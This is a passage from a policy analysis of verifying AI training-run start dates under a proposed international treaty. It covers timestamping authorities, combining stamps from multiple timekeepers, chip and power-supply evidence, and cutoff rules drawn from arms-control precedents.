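At an assumed price of two dollars per chip-hour, completing 10 percent of one run costs about 70 million dollars. An operator with a year's notice could prepare 25 placeholders, but it couldn't use the cluster for anything else that year. Negotiators could limit this further by setting an end date for all exempt runs. The 25 runs would need about nine more years to finish on the same cluster, so a deadline at the end of 2028 would leave time to finish only two.

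An operator might declare a small run to reduce the progress required and then extend it. The operator gains nothing by this if the exemption covers only the declared amount. Declaring a very large run also has a drawback, because the required 10 percent is larger too.

An operator could instead train one model to the 10 percent mark and copy its weights into all 300 plans. Each copy would reflect 5e25 FLOP of real training, but the operator would have done that training only once. If the seed depends on the plan, each plan has different initial weights. The copied weights lead back to only one set of initial weights, so the other 299 plans would fail when the verifier traced their history. Without such seeds, the treaty would need a rule that the same computation can count towards only one run.

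The progress rule penalizes operators that really did start shortly before the cutoff. A run that began on 30 December would be 1.4 percent complete at the cutoff, so it would lose its exemption if the rule required 10 percent. The parties would have to announce the required share well in advance, so that operators knew whether an expensive run could continue before they started it.

### Traces from the chips and the power supply

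A verifier can also look for evidence outside the operator's training log. In Shavit's proposal, firmware on each chip pauses the work at random moments and hashes the part of the model's weights in the chip's memory. In one version, the chip signs this hash, sends it to a server that the verifier trusts, and can't resume work until the server acknowledges it. The server uses its own clock to record when it received the hash.

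In a sample calculation, Shavit assumes one snapshot per chip every ten days. At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce about 170,000 snapshots in the 17 days before the cutoff. These should be traceable to the operator's saved weights if the run began on 15 December, but the server would have no December snapshots that matched the run if it began on 20 January.

This would be excellent evidence, but it requires purpose-built firmware and protection against owners who tamper with their chips. Shavit expects that a capable owner could defeat the electronic protection, so he adds physical inspections of randomly chosen chips.

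Electricity companies already keep records that can help date a large training run. An H100 can draw about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them draw up to 70 megawatts, not counting cooling and other equipment. At that rate, the chips would use nearly 29 gigawatt-hours in 17 days. An electricity company normally meters a customer of this size continuously, and the data center's operator doesn't write the dates in the company's records.

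If the meter shows that the site was almost idle in December, the claimed start is false. High consumption proves much less, because the chips could have been used to answer customers' questions or train a different model. The operator could also have run meaningless work on them to create a record that matched the claim. The records are also much weaker evidence if the site has its own power station or if the suspected state owns the electricity company.

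### A gateway that hashes all traffic

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., ICML, 2026) proposes recording everything that enters or leaves a data centre. A gateway on the cables to the outside world would hash the traffic and send only the hashes to the verifier. The operator would have to keep the traffic and produce any part the verifier later asked for. The verifier could check that part in a secure facility without reading it.

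The operator also must be sure that the gateway doesn't leak the operator's secrets. A passive splitter on the optical fibre that carries the hashes to the verifier sends a copy of the light to the operator, which can confirm that the fibre carries nothing else. Both sides receive each hash at practically the same time and can stamp it with their own clocks. Neither needs to trust the other's clock as long as the stamps agree. They should exchange signed lists of the stamps promptly, perhaps every day. Otherwise, either side could later alter its own records and claim that the other had done so.

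In the running example, the gateway would stamp the arrival of the training data, commands from remote engineers, and any log checkpoints the operator sent out. An operator that claimed to have started on 15 December would need December traffic consistent with that claim, and couldn't add it to the record in January. The precision of the dates depends on how much traffic each hash covers. Cankaya and colleagues mention the extreme case of a single hash for a whole month, which couldn't show whether something happened before midnight on the last day.

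The gateway monitors only traffic that crosses the boundary. A training run exchanges enormous amounts of data between chips inside the building but may send out very little, so low traffic across the boundary in December doesn't prove that the chips were idle. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that their design doesn't directly prevent hidden work and aims instead to stop the results from leaving unnoticed. They are working on similar taps for the network between the chips. These would be considerably more useful for dating a run because they would capture data from the computation itself.

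Storing the outgoing traffic would be affordable. One estimate is that a cluster of 100,000 chips serving customers would produce at most 1,260 petabytes of it a year, under very wasteful assumptions. The hard drives to store it would cost about 22.5 million euros, less than 1 percent of the cost of such a data centre.

The design is still a concept, and Cankaya and colleagues write that it needs empirical validation and attempts by security specialists to break it. Their software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second. A typical cable at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second, though they cite commercial equipment that already works at such speeds. They also assume that inspectors can rule out every other connection to the outside, including radio signals and messages sent through the power lines.

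## Who should operate the time sources under a treaty

Log checkpoints, hashes of saved weights and stamps from a gateway on a data centre's cables can date a training run only if someone honest recorded when they arrived. A timekeeper here is a party that receives hashes from operators and signs each one together with its arrival time.

The candidates are laboratories, agencies, companies and public networks that already keep time or put dates on records for other purposes. No AI treaty has yet given any of them this job. Their current work is documented, but the judgements below about how they would perform under a treaty are original analysis, as are the rule for combining their timestamps and the procedure for replacing operators.

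### How states agree on the time

Even states that distrust each other agree on the time to within billionths of a second. The legal basis for this agreement is the Metre Convention of 1875, whose member states vote on measurement standards at a General Conference, normally every four years. Infobae's *Quiénes son los miembros de la Conferencia General de Pesas y Medidas* (2026) explains that a committee of 18 scientists from different countries supervises the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) near Paris, which computes UTC.

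UTC is based on an average of many laboratories' clocks rather than a single master clock. Each national laboratory runs its own version of UTC, and the BIPM later calculates how far each version was from the average. Collini's *How UTC is computed* describes the monthly routine. By the 4th, nearly 85 laboratories should have sent in the previous month's clock readings and comparisons with other laboratories' clocks. BIPM staff chase missing data, look for unexplained jumps and combine the clocks in a weighted average. More predictable clocks get more weight, up to a limit that prevents any one clock from dominating. From the 10th, the BIPM publishes *Circular T*, which lists the difference between UTC and each laboratory's version at five-day intervals.

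UTC is therefore known exactly only weeks later. Until then, a time server relies on a national laboratory or a satellite system, and the error is tiny. According to BIPM's *Key comparison CCTF-K001.UTC* (2026), the national metrology laboratories of the United States, China and Russia were within 2 nanoseconds of UTC on each of the six dates listed for July 2026. Bulgaria's laboratory had the largest difference of any, at under 8 microseconds. By comparison, the operator in the running example needs to move a date by 36 days, or about 3.1 million seconds.

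A state that submitted false clock data could not shift UTC by a useful amount. If a clock with 1 percent of the total weight jumped by a millisecond and nobody noticed, the average would move by 10 microseconds. The bureau would probably notice, since it excludes about 1 percent of clocks each month for strange behaviour.

Governments can also change UTC by agreement. Since 1972, timekeepers have added 27 leap seconds to keep it in step with the Earth's rotation. In October 2026 the General Conference voted to stop adding them from 20 May 2027. The supervising committee, CIPM (2026), had endorsed that date by March. UTC may then drift up to an hour from astronomical time before anyone corrects it. Infobae reports that Russia cast the only vote against. *World timekeepers approve leap hour to reduce risks to computer systems* (2026), which relays an article in The Guardian, says that Britain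 also opposed the proposal and that Russia was concerned about its GLONASS satellites. In the running example, no leap second can now fall at midnight on 1 January 2028, so Roughtime servers should not need a wider margin of error for one.

### A correct clock and an honest stamp

A timekeeper with an accurate clock can still lie about when a record arrived, like the bribed timestamp authority described earlier. The BIPM's tables would not reveal the lie, because the bureau compares clocks and never sees the timestamps.

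Anyone with a good clock can check the current time repeatedly, but often only the sender and the receiver of a hash know when it arrived. If they disagree, no later measurement can settle the question, because the hash arrives only once.

A dishonest timekeeper can help an operator by stamping a record with a time before it arrived. It can also harm an honest operator by stamping a record late or claiming that it never arrived. States have largely solved the problem of agreeing on the time, so they have to judge each candidate timekeeper mainly on the unsolved problem of getting honest reports of whether and when records arrived.

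### Two faults and an accusation in 2025

Two clock failures at NIST in December 2025 illustrate how an honest timekeeper might fail. Sherman (2025), in *Atomic time source failure at NIST Gaithersburg campus*, reported that the single atomic clock supplying all the site's internet time servers jumped by about 10 milliseconds on 6 December. One server detected the jump and suspended its service, and another shut down for unexplained reasons. Most of the others kept giving out the wrong time because the error was too small to trigger their automatic response.

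Later that month, a long power cut hit NIST's site in Boulder, Colorado. The automatic backup generator failed after two days, and the laboratory had no mains or generator power for about two hours until staff started a reserve generator, according to NIST messages reproduced in *NTP at NIST Boulder has lost power* (2025). Batteries kept the atomic clocks running, but some lost their connection to the systems that measure and distribute the time, Sherman told Michigan Public (2025). The resulting error was 4.8 microseconds, which NIST corrected on 21 December. In *Final update on Dec. 19 incident at Boulder site* (2025), Sherman concluded that the error had not affected internet users, because sending the time over the internet typically adds an uncertainty of about a millisecond.

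Neither error would matter for dating a training run. The Boulder error doesn't appear in the December 2025 edition of BIPM's *Key comparison CCTF-K001.UTC*, where NIST stays within 2.3 nanoseconds of UTC, probably because the table has only one value every five days and NIST had fixed the fault before the next one. With values that far apart, the table also would not reveal a laboratory that ran on a false clock for an afternoon.

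Treaty drafters should look more closely at how NIST decided whether to keep the servers on. Sherman first announced that he would try to switch off the Boulder servers to keep them from spreading the wrong time. When he saw that the error was small, he left them running. That was sensible, but under a treaty an official of one rival state should not have to make such a decision alone, especially just before a cutoff date. The rules could require timekeepers to continue stamping in an emergency and declare a larger margin of error. A stamp that is off by 10 milliseconds is still useful, but an operator with a missing stamp may lose its exemption.

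On 19 October 2025, two months before these failures, China's Ministry of State Security accused the US National Security Agency (NSA) of attacking the National Time Service Center, which generates Beijing Time. The ministry alleged that the NSA had stolen data from staff members' phones, and had later used 42 "special cyberattack weapons" against the centre's networks and tried to break into a key timing system. The Associated Press' *China says the U.S. used dozens of ‘special cyberattack weapons’* (2025) notes that the ministry claimed to have evidence but did not include it in its post. The US Embassy did not address the allegation in its reply and instead accused China of cyberattacks.

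Chinese state media published more details. Cui (2025) reported in *Ministry exposes US plot to tamper with Beijing Time* that the intruders had used stolen login credentials from April 2023, and that the timing system involved was high-precision and ground-based. A technical account by China's computer emergency centre, published by Huanqiu as *铁证如山!美方网攻我国授时中心过程公布*, describes the software and the spying on more than ten employees. All the evidence comes from the Chinese government, and none of these accounts includes an allegation that anyone changed the time.

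Even if the accusation is false, it suggests that China would not accept a time source run by the United States alone. If it is true, a treaty has to account for the risk that spies steal a timekeeper's signing key, as well as the risk of collusion.

### The two states' own laboratories

The monitored state's metrology institute would be the easiest timekeeper to set up. It already has atomic clocks and trained staff, and its time is compared with UTC every month. NIST, for example, typically stays within about a nanosecond of UTC. Operators could reach a domestic institute even if their international connections failed, and their government would have little reason to worry about what the institute might learn from the pattern of timestamps.

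The institute's main weakness is that its government can order it to sign a false date to get the exemption, so an early stamp is weak evidence. A late stamp is still strong evidence. If the institute stamps a record on 20 January, its government can hardly claim later that a foreign rival invented the date.

A rival state's laboratory has an incentive not to help an operator backdate records. If a Chinese operator sends the hash of a record to an American laboratory, and the laboratory signs for it on 15 December, the United States cannot reasonably argue that the operator wrote the record the following January. It knows that the laboratory's clock was right and that the laboratory had no reason to help the operator. The United States would also learn almost nothing about the record from the hash.

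The United States and Russia did something similar under New START, a nuclear arms treaty that expired in February 2026. Each side notified the other of certain changes to its missiles and bombers, often within days, and each kept its own dated copies of the notifications. Most of this exchange ended after Russia suspended its participation in 2023.

The rival might refuse to stamp an honest operator's record, or stamp it weeks late. Without a receipt, the operator can't prove that it sent a record the rival denies receiving. If a treaty relied only on the rival's stamps, the rival could cancel any exemption by withholding them.

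### An international agency

An agency that answers to all the parties has no obvious reason to favour any of them, and running the time source would not be demanding. If fifty data centres each sent a hash every minute, the agency would receive 72,000 a day, or less than one a second. Two agencies already collect dated evidence from states that might prefer to hide something.

The CTBTO, the organisation preparing for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, collects data from about 300 monitoring stations around the world. The treaty is still not in force, but most of the network already operates. Host states usually run the stations. A seismic station typically takes its time from a satellite receiver and signs its data close to the sensor, so that nobody can alter the data undetected on the way. The data reach a centre in Vienna within minutes, where member states can obtain them.

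A false clock at a seismic station would be hard to hide, because seismologists can calculate when an earthquake's waves will reach each station. They would soon notice a station that recorded every earthquake an hour early. No natural event provides a similar check on when a log's hash arrived.

A host state can withhold data even if its stations sign it. In August 2019, after a deadly explosion at a missile test site in northern Russia, several Russian stations that measure radioactive particles stopped transmitting. At least two later resumed and sent the missing data. A Russian official pointed out that sending data was voluntary, since the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty was not in force. Signatures on late data can show that a station's equipment produced the data, but not when, if the host state controlled the equipment during the gap.

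The International Atomic Energy Agency uses its own equipment inside nuclear plants, including cameras that sign their images and electronic seals that record when someone opens or closes them. Inspectors install these devices in tamper-resistant housings, much like the sealed clock described earlier. But in February 2021 Iran stopped giving the agency access to recordings from some of these cameras and said it would keep the recordings for the time being. In June 2022 it removed many of the cameras. Although the agency had designed and installed the equipment, Iran controlled whether the recordings left the country.

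An AI agency should date records by when they arrive and not accept a sealed device's dates for data the operator held back. It should also forward every stamped hash to all the parties within a minute or so, so that each state has its own dated copy. If a bribed employee then added a hash in January and dated it December, the other states would notice that they had never received it.

The agency would make a good timekeeper, but it should not be the only one. It could still reject or lose an honest operator's hash. Its staff come from member states, its servers are in some country's territory, and a power cut there could stop the whole service.

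### Satellite systems

The American GPS, the European Galileo, the Chinese BeiDou and the Russian GLONASS broadcast the time for free. A receiver can compare all four, and users in many countries would very likely notice if a system's owner broadcast a wrong date. The BIPM compares the systems' time with UTC every month and publishes the results in *Circular T*.

A timekeeper can set its clock using a navigation satellite system. The system can't replace the timekeeper, because its satellites don't receive hashes from operators and so can't confirm when a record arrived.

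Relying on a single system would also make the treaty depend on its owner. The American military runs GPS and deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate until May 2000. RNT Foundation's *NIST Loses Time* (2025), a post by a group that campaigns for backup timing systems, notes that many critical services use GPS time, which comes from the US Naval Observatory. China has its own system, BeiDou, which the same group's *China accuses US of cyber breaches at national time centre* (2025) lists among the parts of China's national time system. Neither state is likely to let the other's satellites set the date under a treaty. Each timekeeper could use at least two systems with different owners and raise an alarm if they disagree.

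The systems also count time differently. GPS time is 18 seconds ahead of UTC and BeiDou time is 4 seconds ahead, because neither includes the leap seconds added since it started. Receivers normally correct for this, but without the correction, a clock set from GPS and one set from BeiDou would differ by 14 seconds.

### Neutral states and private companies

Several states outside the main rivalry could run a timekeeper to the required standard. In July 2026, for example, the Swiss and Singaporean laboratories' clocks were both within 8 nanoseconds of UTC. A small state known for neutrality would gain little from either side's training runs, and a proven lie would do it serious harm.

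However, an operator that appears neutral may not be. For decades Crypto AG, a company in neutral Switzerland, sold encryption machines to more than a hundred governments. The CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned the company and had many of the machines made weak enough to break. A small state may also depend on one of the rival powers for trade or defence. Both sides would have good reason to spy on its timekeeper or put pressure on its staff.

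Commercial timestamp authorities already run working services and have thousands of unrelated customers who would leave if they discovered a lie. But a company's home government may be able to compel it to cooperate in secret, and sanctions could force it to withhold service from a foreign operator. A company should therefore count as part of its home state's bloc unless strong evidence shows it is independent.

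### Public beacons and blockchains

Random beacons such as NIST's and drand are useful against postdating, but they can't timestamp logs because they publish values and don't receive hashes.

Bitcoin has one major advantage over a rival's laboratory as a time source. If the rival refuses to stamp an operator's hashes, the operator can put them in a Bitcoin transaction. The rival could then hardly claim that it never received them, because the same block is available to everyone.

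Bitcoin miners could in principle leave out a transaction, but they can't easily tell whose hash it contains. Block dates are imprecise, though, and nobody is responsible for repairing the service if it fails. Bitcoin would therefore be a poor main time source but a useful backup when the operators of the other sources refuse to cooperate.

### Combining several stamps

Every candidate operator could plausibly backdate a record or obstruct one, so a treaty should require timestamps from several operators and combine them by a fixed rule. The rule below extends the one suggested earlier for three witnesses to any number of timekeepers.

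Suppose an operator sends each hash to $n$ timekeepers. Sort their stamps from earliest to latest, and count a missing stamp as later than all the others. The official date $D$ of the record is the $k$-th earliest stamp:

$$t_{(1)} \le t_{(2)} \le \dots \le t_{(n)}, \qquad D = t_{(k)}$$

Let $r$ be the time when the operator actually made the record. An honest timekeeper can't receive the hash before $r$, so any stamp earlier than $r$ must come from a colluder or a stolen key. The official date is earlier than $r$ only if at least $k$ stamps are, so backdating the record takes at least $k$ colluders or stolen keys.

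Suppose an honest operator sends a hash to all $n$ timekeepers on time, but $d$ of them ignore it or stamp it late. The other $n - d$ stamp it on time, so the official date is also on time if $n - d$ is at least $k$. Blocking the record therefore takes $n - k + 1$ uncooperative timekeepers.

If the treaty has to withstand up to $b$ backdaters and up to $d$ obstructors, it needs

$$k = b + 1, \qquad n \ge b + d + 1$$

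A larger $k$ than $b + 1$ would make obstruction easier than necessary.

The verifier doesn't need to worry about the operator hiding stamps, because leaving one out can only make the official date later or leave it unchanged. But the verifier must count only one stamp from each timekeeper, since otherwise a single colluder could supply all $k$ stamps.

### Two states, three timekeepers and seven

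Two states can't reliably date records without a third party. With two timekeepers ($n = 2$), the operator's own state can backdate any record alone if one stamp is enough ($k = 1$), and the rival can block any record alone if the treaty requires both ($k = 2$). The treaty needs three timekeepers, with the second-earliest stamp as the official date, to withstand one that backdates and one that obstructs.

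A larger arrangement might have three timekeepers from each bloc and one neutral, so $n = 7$ and $k = 4$. The table compares an honest record made on 15 December with a forged one made on 20 January, assuming that each bloc does its worst:

| | Honest record of 15 December | Forged record of 20 January |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's bloc (3 stamps) | 15 December | 15 December (false) |
| Neutral (1 stamp) | 15 December | 20 January |
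| Rival bloc (3 stamps) | Missing | 20 January |
| Official date (4th earliest) | 15 December | 20 January |

Both results are correct, but they depend on the neutral timekeeper being honest. If the operator's bloc bribes it, the forged record gets four December stamps and passes. If the rival bribes it, the honest record gets only three stamps and fails.

Using three timekeepers per bloc instead of one doesn't solve this problem if each government controls all of its bloc's timekeepers. Scher and Thiergart expect the main attempts to defeat verification to come from well-resourced states, so a treaty should probably assume such control. Adding neutral timekeepers helps more:

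| Timekeepers per bloc | Neutrals | $n$ | $k$ | Neutrals a bloc must corrupt to backdate or to block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 5 | 2 |

A united bloc is therefore less able to defeat five timekeepers, three of them neutral, than seven with only one neutral. The difficulty is finding three neutral timekeepers that both sides accept.

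Having several timekeepers per bloc still protects against independent thefts and faults. Suppose each timekeeper independently has a 10 percent chance of being corrupt. The chance that enough of them are corrupt to backdate a record is 2.8 percent with three timekeepers and $k = 2$, but 0.27 percent with seven and $k = 4$. Seven also handle breakdowns better, since three can be offline at once if the others cooperate. But if the rival bloc refuses all its stamps, the remaining four are just enough, and a power cut at any of them would block an honest record. With nine timekeepers and $k = 5$, the operator could lose one timekeeper in addition to the rival bloc's and still get its date.

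The number of timekeepers is misleading if several share a weakness. At Gaithersburg, one faulty clock affected every server on the site. If four timekeepers took their time only from GPS, or ran the same flawed signing software, a single attack could make all four issue false timestamps. Timekeepers should therefore use different clocks, software and key storage, and preferably be in different countries.

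### Making lies and refusals visible

A timekeeper that secretly helps one operator would pass most tests, because it could treat every other client honestly. The linked timestamps described earlier could catch it. Each timekeeper would link its stamps in a chain, sign the latest link every minute, and send it to all the other timekeepers. A stamp would count only if it belonged to this chain.

If a timekeeper issued a false December stamp in January, the stamp would not match the link that the other timekeepers already held. If the timekeeper signed a second link for the same minute, it would contradict the first. Two conflicting links are better evidence than a Roughtime malfeasance report, which shows that one of two servers was wrong but not which one. Both links are signed with the same key, so the key's owner either lied or let someone steal the key. Even four colluding timekeepers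 out of seven could not backdate a record without leaving this evidence, as long as one honest timekeeper kept the old links.

Refusals are harder to prove, because a timekeeper can always blame the network. One way to discourage them is to combine the hashes from all operators on both sides into a single Merkle tree every minute and have the timekeepers stamp only the root. A rival that refused to stamp the root would then also be refusing to date its own operators' records. Whoever builds the tree might leave out an operator's hash, but the operator would know within a minute and could send the hash to the timekeepers directly.

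The parties could also test the service by sending hashes of their own at recorded times. If six timekeepers stamp the test hashes within a second of each other and the seventh regularly takes forty minutes, the seventh has a fault or is obstructing. The test works best if timekeepers can't distinguish the test hashes from those of real records.

### Judging and replacing a faulty timekeeper

The BIPM handles faulty clocks without accusing anyone. Collini explains that when a laboratory's readings jump, the staff first check whether one clock jumped or the laboratory's whole version of UTC did. If the whole version jumped, the change should appear in the readings of every clock there and in the comparison with a reference laboratory in Germany. The staff also ask the laboratory for an explanation. If a single clock jumped and the laboratory has not declared the jump properly, they reduce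 the clock's weight or exclude it. A laboratory that sends no data for a year drops out of the published results.

A treaty could suspend any timekeeper that fails a published numerical test, for instance by missing 5 percent of test hashes in a week or signing two contradictory links. Nobody would have to prove bad faith, so the suspension could take effect within hours. Deciding whether a state had cheated, and what to do about it, would be a separate, slower process.

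The process for suspending a timekeeper is bound to be political. New START had a joint commission that worked by agreement between the two sides, so neither could get a ruling the other opposed. The IAEA's board can decide by vote, and in June 2025 it found Iran in breach of its obligations by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. Iran rejected the finding. Baker and colleagues suggest that when a verification system can also impose penalties, several parties should have to approve enforcement, so that no single state can abuse the system. That seems right for sanctions, but requiring the same approval for a routine suspension would let the accused state's allies keep a faulty timekeeper in place.

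A suspended timekeeper needs an immediate replacement, because an empty seat upsets the balance. Suppose bloc B loses one of its three timekeepers in the arrangement of seven and nobody replaces it. If $k$ stays at four, bloc A can block any of B's records, because B's two remaining timekeepers and the neutral one can supply only three stamps. If the parties lower $k$ to three, bloc A's three timekeepers can backdate records without outside help. Each bloc should therefore name reserve timekeepers in advance, keep them running and tested, and put their public keys on the agreed list. The parties should also agree in advance on reserves for the neutral seats, which would be much harder to fill during a dispute.

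The parties also have to decide how to treat a timekeeper's earlier stamps if it proves dishonest. The safest rule is to treat them as missing and keep $k$ the same. In the arrangement of seven, where four stamps are enough, a record with seven prompt stamps could lose any three and still have a prompt official date. It would keep that date even if the rival bloc disowned all three of its own timekeepers to invalidate their stamps. A record with only four stamps would fail after losing one, so operators should collect all seven.

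## Deciding records close to the cutoff date

Honest timekeepers can establish when a record arrived, but a treaty still has to specify which date determines whether a run is exempt, how to treat records that arrive late, and who has to prove what.

### The event that counts

If the date of the first training step decides whether a run began before the cutoff, states can keep their runs in progress. But a first step takes so little compute that operators could prepare hundreds of placeholder runs.

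If the completion date decides, only models finished before the cutoff are exempt. This date is the easiest to prove, because the treaty then exempts a particular set of weights, and a receipt for their hash on 30 December shows that they existed that day. "Finished" is vague, since training can always continue, but the treaty could exempt the weights exactly as they were at the cutoff and count all later training as new. However, states would lose every half-finished run, which might keep some of them from signing.

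If a run is dated by its registration, the relevant date is when the verifier received the declaration of the run. An operator can't backdate that without help from the timekeepers, but declaring a run takes even less effort than carrying out its first step.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains a full draft treaty with no exemption for runs in progress. The treaty bans new training runs above 1e24 FLOP and allows at most 1e23 FLOP of further training for any AI "created" before it entered into force. The definition doesn't settle whether a half-trained model counts as created. If it does, the cluster in the running example could continue an old run for only about 42 minutes. Operators could still use their old models, so someone who trained a model illegally would have a reason to pretend that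 it was old.

For a treaty that does exempt runs in progress, the best solution is probably to require both registration and progress. A run would be exempt if, before the cutoff, the timekeepers had received its plan and a hash of weights from a point when the required share of training, say 10 percent, was complete.

The treaty also has to define the cutoff precisely, for example as "before 00:00:00 UTC on 1 January 2028". Under that wording, a timestamp of exactly midnight UTC is too late.

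### Stated time or receipt time

Suppose an honest operator starts its run on 17 December. Its network link fails at 21:40 on 31 December, and the run reaches the 10 percent mark at 22:30. Engineers restore the link at 03:15 on 1 January, and the hash of the weights arrives a few seconds later. The dishonest operator in the running example starts its run on 20 January and writes a log that begins on 15 December.

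| Rule | Honest operator with a failed link | Operator that starts on 20 January |
|---|---|---|
| The operator's stated event time decides | Exempt | Exempt (wrongly) |
| Receipt time decides, without exceptions | Not exempt (wrongly) | Not exempt |
| Receipt time decides, with up to 24 hours' grace for a proven outage | Exempt | Not exempt |

The strict receipt rule would cost the honest operator about 70 million dollars of computing because of a fault that lasted less than six hours. However, the damage is limited to activity after 21:40, since everything the timekeepers received earlier keeps its date. An operator that had passed the 10 percent mark on Christmas Day would lose nothing. The damage under the rule based on stated times has no such limit, because an operator could lie about any number of weeks of activity.

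### How far a record can be backdated

If the official date is simply the receipt time, every honest entry looks later than it is, because entries wait for the next report. The treaty can correct this by accepting the operator's stated time, provided that the entry arrives with the first report due after that time. The operator then gains a little room to backdate:

$$B = I + \delta + \varepsilon$$

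Here $B$ is the largest possible backdating, $I$ is the interval between reports, $\delta$ is the network delay the treaty permits, and $\varepsilon$ is the uncertainty of the timekeepers' clocks.

Suppose that reports are due every 10 minutes, the permitted delay is 60 seconds and the clocks may be wrong by 10 seconds. The operator sends one report at 12:00, and the next is due at 12:10. That report may arrive as late as 12:11:00, and a clock that is 10 seconds slow will read 12:11:00 when the true time is 12:11:10. The operator could therefore write an entry just before 12:11:10 and date it 12:00:00, so the limit on backdating is 11 minutes and 10 seconds.

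The interval matters far more than the other two terms:

| Reports due | Largest possible backdating | Training the example's cluster can do in that time | Share of the 5e26 FLOP run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 10 minutes | 11 minutes 10 seconds | 2.7e22 FLOP | 0.005% |
| Every day | 24 hours 1 minute 10 seconds | 3.5e24 FLOP | 0.7% |
| Every month (31 days) | 31 days 1 minute 10 seconds | 1.07e26 FLOP | 21% |

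Daily reports would be frequent enough to date a run that lasts for months, but monthly reports would not, because the cluster can exceed the treaty's training limit of 1e26 FLOP within a month. The drop in backdating after the reform of stock option reporting also suggests that shorter reporting intervals are better.

The timing of the reports matters as well as their frequency. If monthly reports were due on the 20th, the operator that starts on 20 January could add an entry dated 21 December to that day's report and claim the exemption. If they were due at midnight on the first of the month, the December report would have arrived almost three weeks earlier, too soon to include the false entry. With a report due at the cutoff, an operator can backdate work across it by at most 70 seconds ($\delta + \varepsilon$), however long the reporting interval is. A treaty should therefore require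 a report at every moment when a rule changes, including the end of each quarter if the treaty sets quarterly compute budgets.

### Who has to prove the date

If records are judged by the operator's stated time, the verifier has to prove that an entry is false. In the running example, it would have to show that no training took place on 15 December in a building its inspectors may never have entered. Judging records by receipt time instead requires the operator to produce a receipt. This seems fairer, because getting a receipt on time takes almost no effort and only the operator can ask for one.

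The operator should have to prove that a run is exempt, and anyone who accuses the operator of forgery should have to prove that to a high standard. Baker and colleagues point out that a declaration can be false, or it can be honest and describe something forbidden. A run whose records arrived late may be forbidden even though nobody lied about it. A state might object that this treats its companies as guilty until they prove their innocence, but the objection is weaker if the treaty separates the exemption from any accusation.

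Scher and colleagues put more of the burden on the operator. In their draft treaty, the parties assume that any unauthorised development above the limits is aimed at superintelligence. If the technical body can't get enough assurance about how a site uses its chips, the operator has to switch them off and let inspectors confirm that they stay off.

The draft also largely avoids disputes about when a new run began. An operator has to report any run above 1e22 FLOP in advance and can't start it until American and Chinese inspectors at the site have approved it in writing. The inspectors then know when it started because they were there. But either side can withhold approval indefinitely, which is the kind of obstruction that the rule for combining several timekeepers' stamps prevents. The method also can't establish when a run began if it started before there were any inspectors.

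### An inventory at the cutoff

The surest way to stop an operator from passing off new work as old is to have it list all its old work in advance. Shortly before the cutoff, each operator would send the timekeepers the hash of an inventory containing:

- every current run, with its plan, its latest saved weights and the state of the optimiser
- every finished model above a certain size, with the hash of its weights and the computation used to train it
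- the hashes of all other saved weights from those runs
- the total number of items and the latest log checkpoint.

The treaty would presume that anything missing from the inventory dates from after the cutoff. As with other commitments, the operator would have to open the whole inventory to the verifier by a set date.

An inventory of large models would be manageable, since Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 1e24 FLOP by the middle of 2025. The register in their draft treaty covers only chips. States would submit it within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force and update it at least every 90 days. The cluster in the running example can do 4.1e26 FLOP in 120 days. A developer could secretly train a model in that period and later describe it as an old one, unless the verifier already had a list of old models.

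Preparing the inventory takes some planning. A recent processor core can hash about 2 gigabytes a second, so hashing the running example's 5.7 petabytes of hourly saved weights would take one core 33 days, or a hundred cores eight hours. An operator that hashes each copy as soon as it saves it has almost nothing left to do on the last day.

Honest operators will still forget to list some files, so the presumption has to be rebuttable. Suppose an engineer finds an unlisted backup in February, and the inventory contains the weights saved an hour before and an hour after it. The verifier can repeat an hour of training from the earlier copy and see whether the result matches the backup. Operators also often convert a model to lower-precision numbers to reduce the cost of running it. The converted file has a different hash, but the verifier can repeat the conversion from the listed weights. A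 file with no such link to the inventory should still be presumed to date from after the cutoff, even if the operator's explanation is plausible.

### Outages and late claims

An operator can protect itself against a failure on the last night by sending its inventory in advance, perhaps weekly in December and daily in the final week. An outage then affects only the changes since the previous day's inventory. Sending inventories in advance doesn't help an operator that reaches the required share of training in the final hours.

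Total isolation is rare, however. A SHA-256 hash is usually written as 64 characters, so it fits in a text message, and an engineer can read it aloud over a satellite phone in a couple of minutes. The treaty should name a second channel for each timekeeper and require someone to answer it at the cutoff.

If every channel fails, the treaty could allow up to 24 hours' grace under these conditions:

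1. The operator reports the outage as soon as it can reach anyone.
2. The late records continue from the last checkpoint that the timekeepers received.
3. Someone other than the operator, such as the network company, confirms the fault.
4. Inspectors may enter the site at once and take their own copy of the log's latest hash.

The grace period raises the limit on backdating from 11 minutes and 10 seconds to just over 24 hours, still far less than the 20 days the operator in the running example needs. But an operator could backdate a run that began on the morning of 1 January to before the cutoff, so the parties should expect some false reports of outages.

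The fourth condition differs from the draft by Scher and colleagues. That draft gives a state 24 hours to admit inspectors to a suspected site, but such an inspection requires consensus in an executive council whose first members are the United States and China, so either country could block an inspection of itself. If inspection is instead a condition of the grace period, an operator that refuses it loses the extra time.

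Operators should also have a few weeks to submit late claims, but only with evidence that someone else held before the cutoff. For example, an operator whose hashes the timekeepers refused might have put them in a Bitcoin block on 30 December. Internal emails, disk images and file dates would not be enough, because the operator could have created all of them later. Training should stop while a claim is pending, or the operator might finish the model before the claim is decided. Scher and colleagues have a similar rule that a run discovered above the limits must halt until the technical body approves it.

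### Cutoff dates in arms control

Under Article IX of the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), a nuclear-weapon state is one that "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 (reprinted in English in East Germany's official gazette, Gesetzblatt, 1969). Five states qualified, but India, which first tested a device in 1974, did not.

No state could easily have backdated a nuclear test, because an explosion shakes the ground or leaves radioactive dust in the air, and other countries record these effects with their own instruments. The negotiators also chose a date that had already passed, so nobody could rush to test before it. An AI treaty can't use a past date in the same way because nobody has been collecting receipts for past training runs. A future date gives operators time to deposit their records, but also to start more runs.

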